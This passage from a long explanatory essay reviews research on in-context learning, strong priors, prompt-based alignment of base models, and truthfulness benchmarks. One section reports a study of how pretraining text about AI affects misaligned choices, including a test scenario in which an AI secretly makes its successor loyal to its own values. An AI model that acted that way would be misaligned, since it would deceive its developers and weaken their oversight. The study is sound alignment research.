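- Arbitrary labels such as numbers, letters or symbols, in a prompt that doesn't describe the task. Each symbol consistently stands for one real label, so a good score requires task learning.
- Correct natural labels, which allow both.

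Pan and colleagues found that models tended to treat "0" as negative, so they reassigned the arbitrary labels at random for every prompt.

The models came from three families, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, and ranged from 350 million to 175 billion weights. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly level as the models got larger and as the number of examples rose to 32. Even the smallest models could recognise tasks to some extent. With eight examples, the smallest GPT-3 beat random guessing by about 10 points and the smallest OPT by about 5.

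With arbitrary labels, by contrast, small models did poorly, and extra examples didn't help. Large models improved steadily with more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and the 66-billion-weight OPT matched the accuracy they had with correct natural labels. The largest LLaMA also improved but remained less accurate than it was with correct natural labels. Accuracy improved more on sentiment than on *natural language inference*, the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

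These results partly explain why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from randomizing the labels. Most of their experiments used 16 examples and models with 13 billion weights or fewer, and the performance gap between correct and random labels is small in that range. It widens with larger models and more examples.

Accuracy with random labels doesn't rise with model size, but this is weaker evidence about task recognition than Pan and colleagues suggest. If a large model uses the example pairs, random pairs will mislead it. Better task recognition could therefore raise its accuracy while the misleading pairs lower it by the same amount.

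The arbitrary-label test doesn't fully separate learning from recognition either, because a model may recognise the familiar task and need to learn only the new symbols. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition. The distinction is still useful in practice, because the smaller models couldn't learn those symbols from 32 examples.

### Common tasks

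A model recognises a task more easily when the task appeared often in its training text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Embers of Autoregression* by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 pairs of tasks that need nearly the same skill but differ in how often people write about them.

Their clearest case is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Three shifts are common on the web. A shift of 1 is the obvious textbook example, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13. The prompt stated the shift and gave one worked example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, and at least half with a shift of 13. It decoded less than 3% with each of the other 22 shifts, including 2% with a shift of 2.

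| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1 | 82% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Write in Pig Latin | Add "-ay" to each word | 39% | Add "-uv" to each word | 13% |
| Form a word from a list of words | Join the first letters | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Apply a formula | 9/5 of x, plus 32 | 33% | 7/5 of x, plus 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
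| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The last two rows are useful to compare. In a large public crawl of the web, McCoy and colleagues found about 150 mentions of alphabetical order for every mention of reverse alphabetical order, but descending order came up slightly more often than ascending order. If GPT-4 had trouble reversing orders in general, it should have struggled with descending numbers too.

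Frequency also affected accuracy across versions of the same rare task. Pig Latin moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "-ay", but its users disagree about words that begin with a vowel. McCoy and colleagues searched another collection of text and found 68 descriptions that add "-way" to such words, 46 that add "-ay", 26 that add "-yay" and 8 that add "-hay". None added "-say". GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 42% for the most common version down to 23%, although the versions differ by at most a letter or so, and only on some words.

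The counts come from public collections of text, because OpenAI has not released GPT-4's training data. In the web crawl, 13 is by far the most common shift, yet GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that its training text may have contained more articles explaining ciphers and fewer forum posts than the crawl. Still, difficulty doesn't explain the cipher results well. If anything, a shift of 2 should be easier than a shift of 3, because it involves less counting.

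### Common sentences

GPT-4 also did better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text. McCoy and colleagues enciphered ordinary news sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", and scrambled ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?", by shifting each letter 13 places. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the scrambled ones. When it reversed the order of the words in a list, it scored 97% if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

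Decoding a cipher leaves no room for opinion about the answer, so it may seem odd that likelihood matters. Bayes' rule accounts for it:

p(answer | cipher text) ∝ p(answer) × p(cipher text | answer)

For someone who decodes perfectly, the second factor is zero for every answer except the right one, so the first factor, the prior probability of the sentence, has no effect. When a model is unsure how the cipher works, the second factor is well above zero for several answers, and the prior helps decide between them. The prior has more influence when the model can work out less from the cipher.

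GPT-4's mistakes follow this pattern. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each ordinary sentence. The changed bridge sentence ended in "their owl", but GPT-4 decoded it as "their own". In another sentence, it turned "otters" into "others". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more familiar sentence more often than the correct one. GPT-4 could hardly decode a shift of 10, and some of its answers were unrelated to the input. It decoded a sentence about choosing voices carefully as a well-known saying that excellence is a habit, and one about a professor who founded a newspaper as the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy.

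The prior makes answers sensible, which can help. A model that turns "owl" into "own" will also correct real typing errors, and many users want that. But the prior also makes mistakes harder to notice. Someone who can't read the cipher will notice an error if the decoding is garbled, but not if it is a line of Shakespeare.

### A model trained to reason

GPT-4 had to answer straight away. Later models reason at length first, which should give them more than the prior to work from. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an OpenAI model from September 2024 given extra training in writing out a chain of reasoning before it answers.

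With o1-preview, most of the difference between common and rare tasks disappeared. When asked to join letters from a list of words, the model scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. To see whether the tests had become too easy, McCoy and colleagues made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i". The model then did substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse order. On ciphers, it performed similarly with shifts of 13 and 12 for likely sentences, but did better with 13 for less likely ones.

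The likelihood of the answer still made a large difference. On shift ciphers, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely. It did much better overall than GPT-4 had in the earlier study, but it was no less sensitive to likelihood, with a gap of 45 points compared with GPT-4's 38.

OpenAI hid the model's reasoning but reported how many tokens it took. The model used far more tokens to join second letters than first letters, though it got almost all of both right. Extra reasoning can therefore hide the effect of a task's rarity on the scores, but the effect still appears in the token count. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the prior might act both when the model writes its reasoning and when it chooses between possible lines of reasoning. They propose letting models run code for such tasks, because code that shifts letters works equally well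 for every shift.

The failure rate of one of the first reasoning models is poor evidence of how often current ones fail. Its successors may well solve all these ciphers, and then only harder tests or token counts could show whether they still favor likely answers.

### When π is 462

In the cipher tests, the prior filled a gap in the model's ability, but it can also override the prompt when the task is trivial. For *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. They gave prizes to 11 of the 99 entries. They attributed the failures on four of the winning tasks to a *strong prior*, meaning that the model repeats something familiar from training instead of following the prompt.

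One of the four, called Redefine, works as follows:

1. The prompt gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning, for example "Redefine π as 462."
2. It asks an easy question that depends on the new meaning, such as what the first digit of π is.
3. The test allows two answers. Here they are 4, which fits the new definition, and 3, which fits the usual one.
4. The researchers compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two answers and count the higher one as its choice. Guessing would score 50%.

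People find this task easy, and contractors who checked a sample of the questions agreed with the intended answer every time. But in every model family tested, the largest model did worse than the smallest. The smallest models all scored above 50%, while in over half of the families the largest scored 50% or below.

McKenzie and colleagues think larger models have learned the usual meanings more firmly and so are less able to set them aside. That is plausible, but the small models may have scored well without understanding the redefinition. A model that had never learned anything about π might choose 4 just because a 4 has recently appeared in the prompt and a 3 has not. If the small models never understood the redefinition, the larger ones didn't lose an ability that the smaller ones had.

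The downward trend doesn't always continue. Wei, Kim and colleagues found in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) that on six of the eleven prize-winning tasks, performance fell with size and then recovered in larger models. Redefine was not one of the six. When they put one worked example in the prompt, performance on every task that had been getting worse with size either recovered in the largest models or levelled off. Where it levelled off, larger models did no worse than smaller ones but may still have answered wrongly.

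Examples can't help if they are also compatible with the familiar answer. Another of the four tasks, Resisting Correction, tells the model to repeat its input exactly and shows sentences followed by perfect copies. The last sentence contains a mistake, such as "prios" for "priors", and larger models corrected it more often. The example sentences had no mistakes, so "copy exactly" and "copy, but fix any errors" produce the same outputs for them. In the Bayesian account, each example has a likelihood ratio of 1 between those two rules and leaves the prior odds unchanged. The instruction does rule out fixing errors, but as size increased, instruction-tuned models from OpenAI and Anthropic got worse at the task even faster than base models did.

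GPT-4, the newest model in the contest's results, also failed some of these tasks. In Memo Trap, the model has to end a famous saying with a different word, for example finishing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". GPT-4 did worse on this task than guessing, and worse than every GPT-3 model.

### Making the instruction count for more

Douglas, Draguns and Gavenčiak (2024), in *Mitigating the Problem of Strong Priors in LMs with Context Extrapolation*, gave the problem a precise definition and a partial remedy. They divide a prompt into a task description T, which may include examples, and the data D that follows it. D induces a strong prior if the model's probabilities for the next token are nearly the same with and without T:

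δ( p(next token | T, D), p(next token | D) ) ≤ ε

Here δ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of tokens, and ε is a small threshold. A strong prior in this sense isn't necessarily a fault. If someone asks for the ordinary alphabet and the text so far is "A B C D E", the model will write F with or without the request, and F is correct.

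When the familiar continuation is wrong, the task description often still pushes the probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough. The remedy, *context extrapolation*, is to measure that push and enlarge it. The model reads the original prompt and also a weakened one without the task description. For each possible token, the method takes the two *logits*, the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities, and combines them:

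new logit = L_O + α(L_O − L_W)

L_O is the logit from the original prompt, L_W is the logit from the weakened prompt, and α sets how far to extrapolate. Douglas and colleagues illustrate this by asking GPT-2 for the alphabet without H, in a prompt where the text has already reached G.

| | Logit for H | Logit for I | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened prompt | −68.1 | −73.8 | About 300 to 1 for H |
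| Original prompt | −74.8 | −77.8 | About 20 to 1 for H |
| Extrapolated, α = 4 | −101.6 | −93.8 | About 2,400 to 1 for I |

The odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their logits, and a difference of d gives odds of e^d to 1. The instruction to leave out H reduced the odds in H's favour from 300 to 1 to 20 to 1. The instruction clearly affected GPT-2, though the model would still almost always have written H. In log odds, the prior contributes 5.7 towards H and the instruction contributes 2.7 towards I. Extrapolation multiplies the instruction's contribution by 1 + α, as if the evidence in the last section's formula counted several times, and leaves the prior's contribution unchanged. H therefore becomes less likely than I once α is greater than about 1.1.

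They tested the method on eleven models and four sets of tasks. Three sets came from the contest, including Redefine, and the fourth asked for altered versions of common sequences. With α set to 2, it raised the probability of a correct answer in 41 of the 44 combinations of model and task. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Redefine, ordinary prompt | Redefine, α = 2 | Altered sequences, ordinary prompt | Altered sequences, α = 2 |
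|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 47.8 | 59.2 | 0.4 | 26.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.8 | 83.6 | 41.2 | 58.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.7 | 87.2 | 47.8 | 66.9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | 51.4 | 79.1 | 52.6 | 64.9 |

The paper gives the average gain as 10 percentage points in one place and 30 in another, but its 44 individual results average to a gain of about 15 points. For Redefine alone, the average rises from 57% to 73%.

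These gains came without retraining, so the models must already have been extracting more information from the instructions than their answers showed. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the strong-prior failures, that the model ignores the prompt. The method enlarges an instruction's effect on the probabilities, so it can't help when the instruction doesn't move them in the right direction at all. This may be why the smaller GPT-2 models gained so little on Redefine.

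The method requires two passes through the model for each token and some way of deciding which part of the prompt is the task. Setting α too high amplifies errors, and results on Redefine often got worse when α went above 2. The largest uncertainty is how much the method would reduce accuracy on ordinary prompts, where the familiar answer is usually right, because Douglas and colleagues tested only tasks on which a strong prior was likely to cause problems.

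## How far a prompt alone produces aligned behaviour

An AI system is *aligned* to the extent that it does what people want it to do. If a user asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might reply with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, then another about the big bang. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, attributes this example to Jan Leike, who was then working on alignment at OpenAI. The reply is fine as text, since a page of writing exercises might look like that, but it is useless as an answer.

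OpenAI's remedy was to train GPT-3 further, which produced InstructGPT. Leike told Kahn that the new model would still sometimes ignore an instruction or write something toxic, and that someone could easily get it to be more racist because it followed instructions so well. The alternative is to leave the weights unchanged and write a better prompt. If that works, the prior must already contain most of what makes a good assistant, and the prompt only has to bring it out.

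### An argument about GPT-3

In a 2020 post, the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that alignment would become the main obstacle to getting useful work out of models like GPT-3. GPT-3 could add numbers, but it did better when people first showed it a few worked sums. Wentworth saw this as a small alignment problem, because the difficulty lay in telling the model what they wanted. He distinguished alignment from capability, which is how closely the model's text matches what people would write. Alignment depends on whether, if a person had written the prompt, the text that followed would probably contain what the user wants.

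Such a prompt is easy to write for a sum but much harder to write for a cheap fusion generator, because most of what people have written about such generators is crank science or fiction. A model that matched human writing perfectly would produce more crank science or fiction, even if it contained the knowledge needed for a better answer. Wentworth expected capability to keep improving as developers built larger models, but he saw no comparable way to improve prompts.

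John Maxwell replied in the comments that GPT-3 weakened an older argument for the danger of AI. According to that argument, human values are too complicated for anyone to specify, so a powerful system would probably pursue something else. But a model that predicts human writing well has to learn a lot about what people value, so people can use examples to indicate those values instead of writing them down. Maxwell compared this to teaching a network what a koala looks like after it has learned to tell many other animals apart. He thought human values might be harder to identify than koalas, but only as a matter of degree. If "human values" was too vague, he suggested, the system could predict what a committee of famous moral philosophers would endorse.

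Wentworth agreed that a good enough model would contain human values somewhere, but doubted that the examples would identify them. To illustrate his koala argument with invented numbers, suppose that people label 1,000 photographs and mistake 20 wombats for koalas. A model that has learned what a koala is will match 980 of the labels, while one that has learned what these people *call* a koala will match all 1,000, so training on the labels favours the second model. Similarly, examples of approved answers specify what people approve of, which is only a proxy for what is good. More computing power makes this worse, because a stronger model has the capacity to represent the labellers' mistakes.

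Maxwell suggested that the system could keep several interpretations that fit the examples and ask people about the cases where they disagree. Wentworth thought this missed the problem, because the examples already determine that the system should predict the proxy. He allowed that such methods might work on weak systems. Maxwell complained that the argument had shifted away from prompts, and that nobody had properly justified the claim that every simple method must fail once a system is powerful enough.

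Experiments with base models bear on Maxwell's claim, at least when the goal is only a polite and harmless assistant. They can also test part of Wentworth's argument, because a model that predicts what people write should repeat their mistakes. But experiments on models this weak can't settle his forecast about very powerful systems.

### Fourteen invented conversations

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic tried to align base models with a prompt. They defined an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless. Their prompt consisted of 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, before the team had built any tests.

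They then wrote about 200 test items, each with a better and a worse response to the same query, and checked which response the model favoured. They measured this by how much the query raised the response's probability:

log [ p(response | query) / p(response) ]

Dividing by the response's own probability matters when the two responses differ greatly in length, because a longer text usually has a lower probability.

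The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion weights. The prompt raised their accuracy and made it improve faster with size. This was true even of the items on harmlessness, although none of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The examples can't have taught the models to refuse, so that behaviour must have come from the prior. Presumably, people who are polite and accurate in the training text also tend not to help with crimes. On the Bayesian account, the conversations made one kind of speaker more probable, along with habits of that speaker that the examples never showed.

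Toxicity followed a similar pattern. Askell and colleagues gave the models 1,000 openings, half of them toxic, and ran an automatic toxicity detector on the continuations. Larger models wrote more toxic text without the prompt, but toxicity appeared to fall with size when the prompt was included. The prompt also made the smaller models worse at writing Python code but improved the two largest.

Human judges compared pairs of models about 6,000 times and preferred the full prompt to a version with a single conversation. Askell and colleagues left out models with no prompt because such models would rarely have kept to a dialogue format. The comparisons therefore show that the long prompt beats the short one, but not how much either adds to the pretrained prior.

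The same team found a way to move the prompt's effect into the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning on the prompt does something different. A model that reads the numbers from 1 to 63 expects 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list gets better at continuing a count, but it doesn't expect to see 64 straight away. So Askell and colleagues trained a copy of the model to give, without the prompt, the same probabilities that the original gives with it:

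loss = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

Here C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the copy. D_KL, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero when they match. This procedure, *context distillation*, builds the effect of examples into the prior. The copy did about as well as the prompted model on many of the tests, although judges preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time.

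Askell and colleagues didn't expect prompts to solve the whole alignment problem. They worried that a prompted model could only imitate some blend of the people in its training text. Such a model might imply that it can book a flight, for instance, because a human assistant could. It would be copying how honest people talk, but the claim would be false coming from a language model. This resembles Wentworth's worry about proxies, in a case where the error is obvious.

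### Three examples for every question

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) found in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* that a much shorter prompt was enough for many purposes. Their prompt, URIAL, is about 1,000 tokens long. It opens with instructions to be helpful, polite, honest and harmless, followed by three questions with example answers. The questions are about types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole some money. The answers share a style, with a friendly opening, a numbered list where one fits, and a short summary. The answer about torture comforts the user, explains the ethical problem and suggests something constructive.

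The same three examples come before every query, so they can't supply facts for answers on other topics. When the base model Mistral-7B was given this prompt and asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, it correctly gave the new name as Meta, a fact that came from its pretrained prior. The instruction-tuned version answered that the name hadn't changed.

Lin and colleagues tested the prompt on 1,000 requests, of which 800 were ordinary and 200 were harmful or hostile. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-4 graded the answers to the ordinary requests on five qualities, including helpfulness, and ChatGPT graded the answers to the harmful or hostile requests on safety.

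| Model | Prompt or training | Helpfulness | Safety | Average of all six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No examples | 3.05 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | Examples in a plain style | 3.32 | 1.97 | 3.18 |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL, three examples | 4.22 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-7B | URIAL, eight examples | 4.08 | 4.97 | 4.37 |
| Llama-2-7B | Instruction-tuned | 4.10 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7B | URIAL, three examples | 4.57 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
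| Mistral-7B | Instruction-tuned | 4.36 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70B | No examples | 3.70 | 1.50 | 3.33 |
| Llama-2-70B | URIAL, one example | 4.60 | 4.88 | 4.62 |
| Llama-2-70B | URIAL, three examples | 4.72 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-70B | Instruction-tuned | 4.50 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

On the two stronger base models, prompting with three examples worked slightly better than the official tuning. Using a different set of three examples changed the average score on Mistral-7B only from 4.63 to 4.64.

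In the table, both sizes of Llama 2 scored about 1.5 for safety with no examples, so the prior doesn't make a model refuse harmful requests by default. The larger model was more helpful but no safer. The rise to 4.96 with three examples is partly unsurprising, since one of them shows a safe answer to a harmful request. But the version with only one example, a question about renewable energy, still scored 4.88. Its prompt still included an instruction to be harmless, which the model could evidently follow without a demonstration.

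Lin and colleagues designed URIAL after studying what instruction tuning changes. They took the tuned Llama-2-7B's answers and, for each token, gave the base model all the preceding text and ranked its predictions for the next token. The tuned model's token was the base model's top prediction 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The exceptions were mostly words of style or caution, such as "However", "sorry" and "Remember". Lin and colleagues took this as strong support for the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the idea that a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining and that tuning mainly teaches it a way of talking to users.

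Tuning changes few tokens, but those few may matter a great deal. One changed token near the start can determine whether the rest is a refusal or instructions for torture. At every step, the base model was given the tuned model's preceding words. Once an answer has begun with an apology and "I cannot", a base model can finish the refusal without further training, because such sentences usually continue that way. The percentages therefore show that the base model can continue a good answer, but not that it tends to start one.

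### Where more examples stop helping

URIAL does less well on MT-Bench, a test in which a model answers a question and then a follow-up, and GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) uses this test to compare base models that have URIAL in the prompt with the official instruction-tuned versions.

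| Model | URIAL, first answer | Tuned, first answer | URIAL, follow-up | Tuned, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL's prompt beats tuning only on the first answers of Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, the 70-billion-parameter model's first-answer score hardly improved with URIAL, while the tuned version's rose from 7.37 to 8.96. URIAL's early successes may therefore owe as much to the weak tuning of 2023 as to its three examples.

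The examples contribute less than they appear to. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable next token, and their software also penalised repetition. With these settings and no examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.52 on first answers, compared with 6.99 with URIAL and 8.06 for the tuned version. The corresponding scores for Llama-3.1-8B were 6.25, 6.95 and 8.27. On both models, URIAL's three examples closed only about a third of the gap between the base model and the tuned one. When Zhao and colleagues let the models choose tokens more randomly, the base model without examples got much worse but the tuned model hardly changed, because a base model's most probable answer is often decent, but it also gives bad answers a lot of probability.

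Zhao and colleagues also repeated, for open-ended questions, the kind of test that Min and colleagues had run with random labels. These are first-answer scores for prompts with URIAL's three examples, altered in various ways:

| What the prompt contains | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
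| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers to other questions of the same kind | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Answers to questions of a different kind | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Prompts with only the answers did almost as well as prompts with complete examples. So the model needs to see the style of a good answer, but its prior already leads it to address the question. Mismatched questions and answers contradict that prior and are evidence that the text is a jumble. Five of the six scores for such prompts were lower than the same model's score with no examples. Wrong labels did little harm in Min and colleagues' classification tasks, but a wrong label is still a permissible answer, while a reply to a different question doesn't fit the task even if it is well written.

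Adding a large number of examples didn't help much, as we would expect if examples mostly convey a style. Scores on first answers rose until the prompt had between 10 and 30 examples, then levelled off. Choosing examples carefully worked better than adding them at random. Zhao and colleagues tried 100 candidates for a fourth example, kept the one that raised the MT-Bench score most, and repeated this for a fifth and sixth, which brought Llama-3.1-8B to 7.81. But because they selected the examples using MT-Bench, that score may overstate the general benefit, and the gains on another benchmark were less consistent.

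With up to 50 examples, Mistral-7B-v0.2 gave about equally good first answers whether it was fine-tuned on the examples or shown them in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B's first answers were better with 3 to 30 examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. All the examples were single exchanges. Fine-tuning on them still improved follow-up answers, but putting more of them in the prompt made follow-up answers worse, eventually worse than with no examples. The prompted model seems to have treated the absence of follow-ups as part of the pattern. Adding a second exchange to each of URIAL's examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the tuned version's 7.73.

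URIAL's written instructions made no noticeable difference to any of these scores, but MT-Bench mostly measures helpfulness. Zhao and colleagues didn't test safety, where the instructions probably matter more.

### Copying a tuned model's answers

A base model that scores low may still produce good answers, but only some of the time. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) examined individual samples. When asked what medicine to take for a cold, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave some sensible advice in one sample, a warning about antibiotics in another, and a block of computer data listing two drugs in a third. The tuned version covered most of the useful points in a single long answer.

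Lake and colleagues found the same pattern in 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as whether the gender wage gap is a myth. The base model usually said yes or no, often changing its answer between samples, while the tuned model usually presented both sides. Material that appeared only in the base model's answers tended to be unhelpful. They concluded that tuning filters and combines what the base model already produces, and adds little.

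They then tried to make the base model reproduce the tuned model's answers. They measured the similarity of two answers by dividing the number of distinct word stems they share by the number that appear in either. Two answers by the tuned model to the same open-ended advice question had an average similarity of 0.34. With the best prompt, the base model's similarity to the tuned model's answers reached 0.33. On the disputed questions, the figures were 0.36 and 0.31.

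But the best prompt included a summary of the tuned model's answer to the same question the base model had to answer. That makes a match in wording less surprising, and it requires running the tuned model first. The metric also uses the closest match among five samples, because the aim was to find out whether the base model *can* give such an answer. It doesn't measure how often the model does so, which matters to a user who gets only one reply. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters.

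On this evidence, Maxwell was largely right about assistants. A few examples can locate a polite, informed and mostly harmless assistant among the behaviours a model has learned from human text, though the result is less reliable than a tuned model and gets worse as a conversation continues. However, manner is an easy target because people can see whether an answer has it.

### Learning people's mistakes

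Truthfulness is harder to get from a prompt, because training text contains popular errors, often stated confidently. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions, on subjects such as health, law and finance, that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. People answered 94% of them truthfully. The best of the models tested, which included GPT-2 and GPT-3, answered 58% truthfully, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

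Wentworth's argument implies this result, since a larger model is better at predicting what people write and so should also be better at predicting their mistakes. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning models with an objective other than imitating web text was a more promising way to improve truthfulness than making them larger.

However, Askell and colleagues report in a footnote that their 14 conversations improved the largest models' TruthfulQA scores only slightly, while using examples from TruthfulQA itself as the prompt raised the scores much more. They inferred that the benchmark doesn't pose a difficult alignment problem. If so, the models had learned both the truth and the misconception, and the examples determined which one they gave, much as Maxwell would have expected.

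The models may instead have learned to reject whatever most people believe, since TruthfulQA consists largely of trick questions and its examples fit that rule too. The rule would score well on the benchmark but fail on ordinary questions, where most people are right. We therefore can't tell from a higher TruthfulQA score which rule the models picked up. The models are also old, so their scores are weak evidence of how truthful current ones are.

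### Reading about AI

Web text about AI includes a lot of fiction and research about systems that deceive people or seize power. A prompt that begins "You are an AI assistant" might therefore lead a model to predict that the assistant will behave the same way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models from scratch on different sets of text.

The researchers trained four main models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality material. For one model, they removed most text about AI. For two others, they added artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave badly or well in high-stakes situations. These documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

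The test had 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The artificial documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, with thousands of documents for each. The other 1,503 had no documents, to show whether any effect would spread. These are the percentages of misaligned choices by the base models:

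| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents had a very large effect, including on scenarios they didn't cover. The effect of the bad documents is much less convincing. They raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, where chance would give 50%, so the model went from slightly favouring the aligned action to favouring neither. On the other scenarios, nothing changed. The better evidence that ordinary web text does harm is that the model improved after the researchers removed text about AI. But their filter removed neutral discussion as well as text about dangerous AI, so it isn't clear which removal caused the improvement.

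All four models then had the same instruction tuning. With the same prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, against 9% for the one whose training data included text about well-behaved AI. The gap might be smaller with other tuning data, because Tice and colleagues' safety examples mostly covered toxic or dangerous requests and had little on deception or seeking power.

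After tuning, the model trained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. This doesn't fit the simple view that models imitate the behaviour described in their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train a model out of it. Their documents about well-behaved AI also often describe an AI that considers the bad option and rejects it, which might help explain why adding them worked better than removing text.

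Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well through a long task, which models of this size can't carry out. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, because of the cost, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. Training on the good documents didn't stop later training on narrow harmful data from causing bad conduct on other topics. It also lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

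The documents about well-behaved AI don't need to be in the training data from the start. Tice and colleagues took a finished base model and trained it on another billion tokens, half of them from these documents. After instruction tuning, it made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model whose training included such documents throughout and contained about eleven times as many tokens of them.

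## When examples override the prior

Prompts like URIAL work because a base model can already imitate a polite and careful assistant. Examples with flipped labels are harder to follow because they require answers that the prior makes unlikely. Whether a model gives those answers depends on its size, the number of examples, any post-training, and the task.

### Larger models

Lu and colleagues tested five families of models on prompts in which they flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all. GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, which specialises in computer code, came from OpenAI. PaLM, with 8, 62 or 540 billion weights, and Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of each, came from Google. Every prompt had 16 examples per label, so 32 on a two-way task.

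The small models' scores changed little, however many labels were wrong. The largest models' scores fell far below the 50% expected from guessing. Text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, was the clearest case. Its average accuracy fell from 90.3% with natural labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. If it had followed the flipped labels as reliably as the natural ones, it would have scored 9.7%. PaLM's lowest score was 31%.

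Lu and colleagues concluded that the ability to override the prior emerges with scale, even though larger models presumably have stronger priors to overcome.

GPT-3 fits this conclusion poorly. Its largest version has 175 billion weights, but its accuracy fell only to about chance when every label was flipped. Lu and colleagues counted all the GPT-3 models as small because they behaved like small models, which makes the link between size and flipping partly true by definition. The PaLM models are better evidence because they had the same training data and differ only in size.

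When "foo" and "bar" replaced the natural labels, small models also lost much more accuracy than large ones and gained less from extra examples. The size a model needed depended on the task. On a set of natural language inference questions, PaLM did no better than guessing at 8 and 62 billion parameters but far better at 540 billion. On hate speech, the jump came between 8 and 62 billion. On sentiment and question type, even small models could beat guessing.

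A model given arbitrary labels may only be learning new names for the answers to a familiar task, so Lu and colleagues also tested models on an unfamiliar one. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, labeled by which side of a hidden linear boundary it fell on. The largest Codex model beat guessing by 19 percentage points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. The largest model's advantage is modest, but it is hard to explain as recognition of a familiar task.

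Models almost always did better with arbitrary labels than with flipped ones, as the Bayesian account predicts.

### Dropping the prior without learning the new rule

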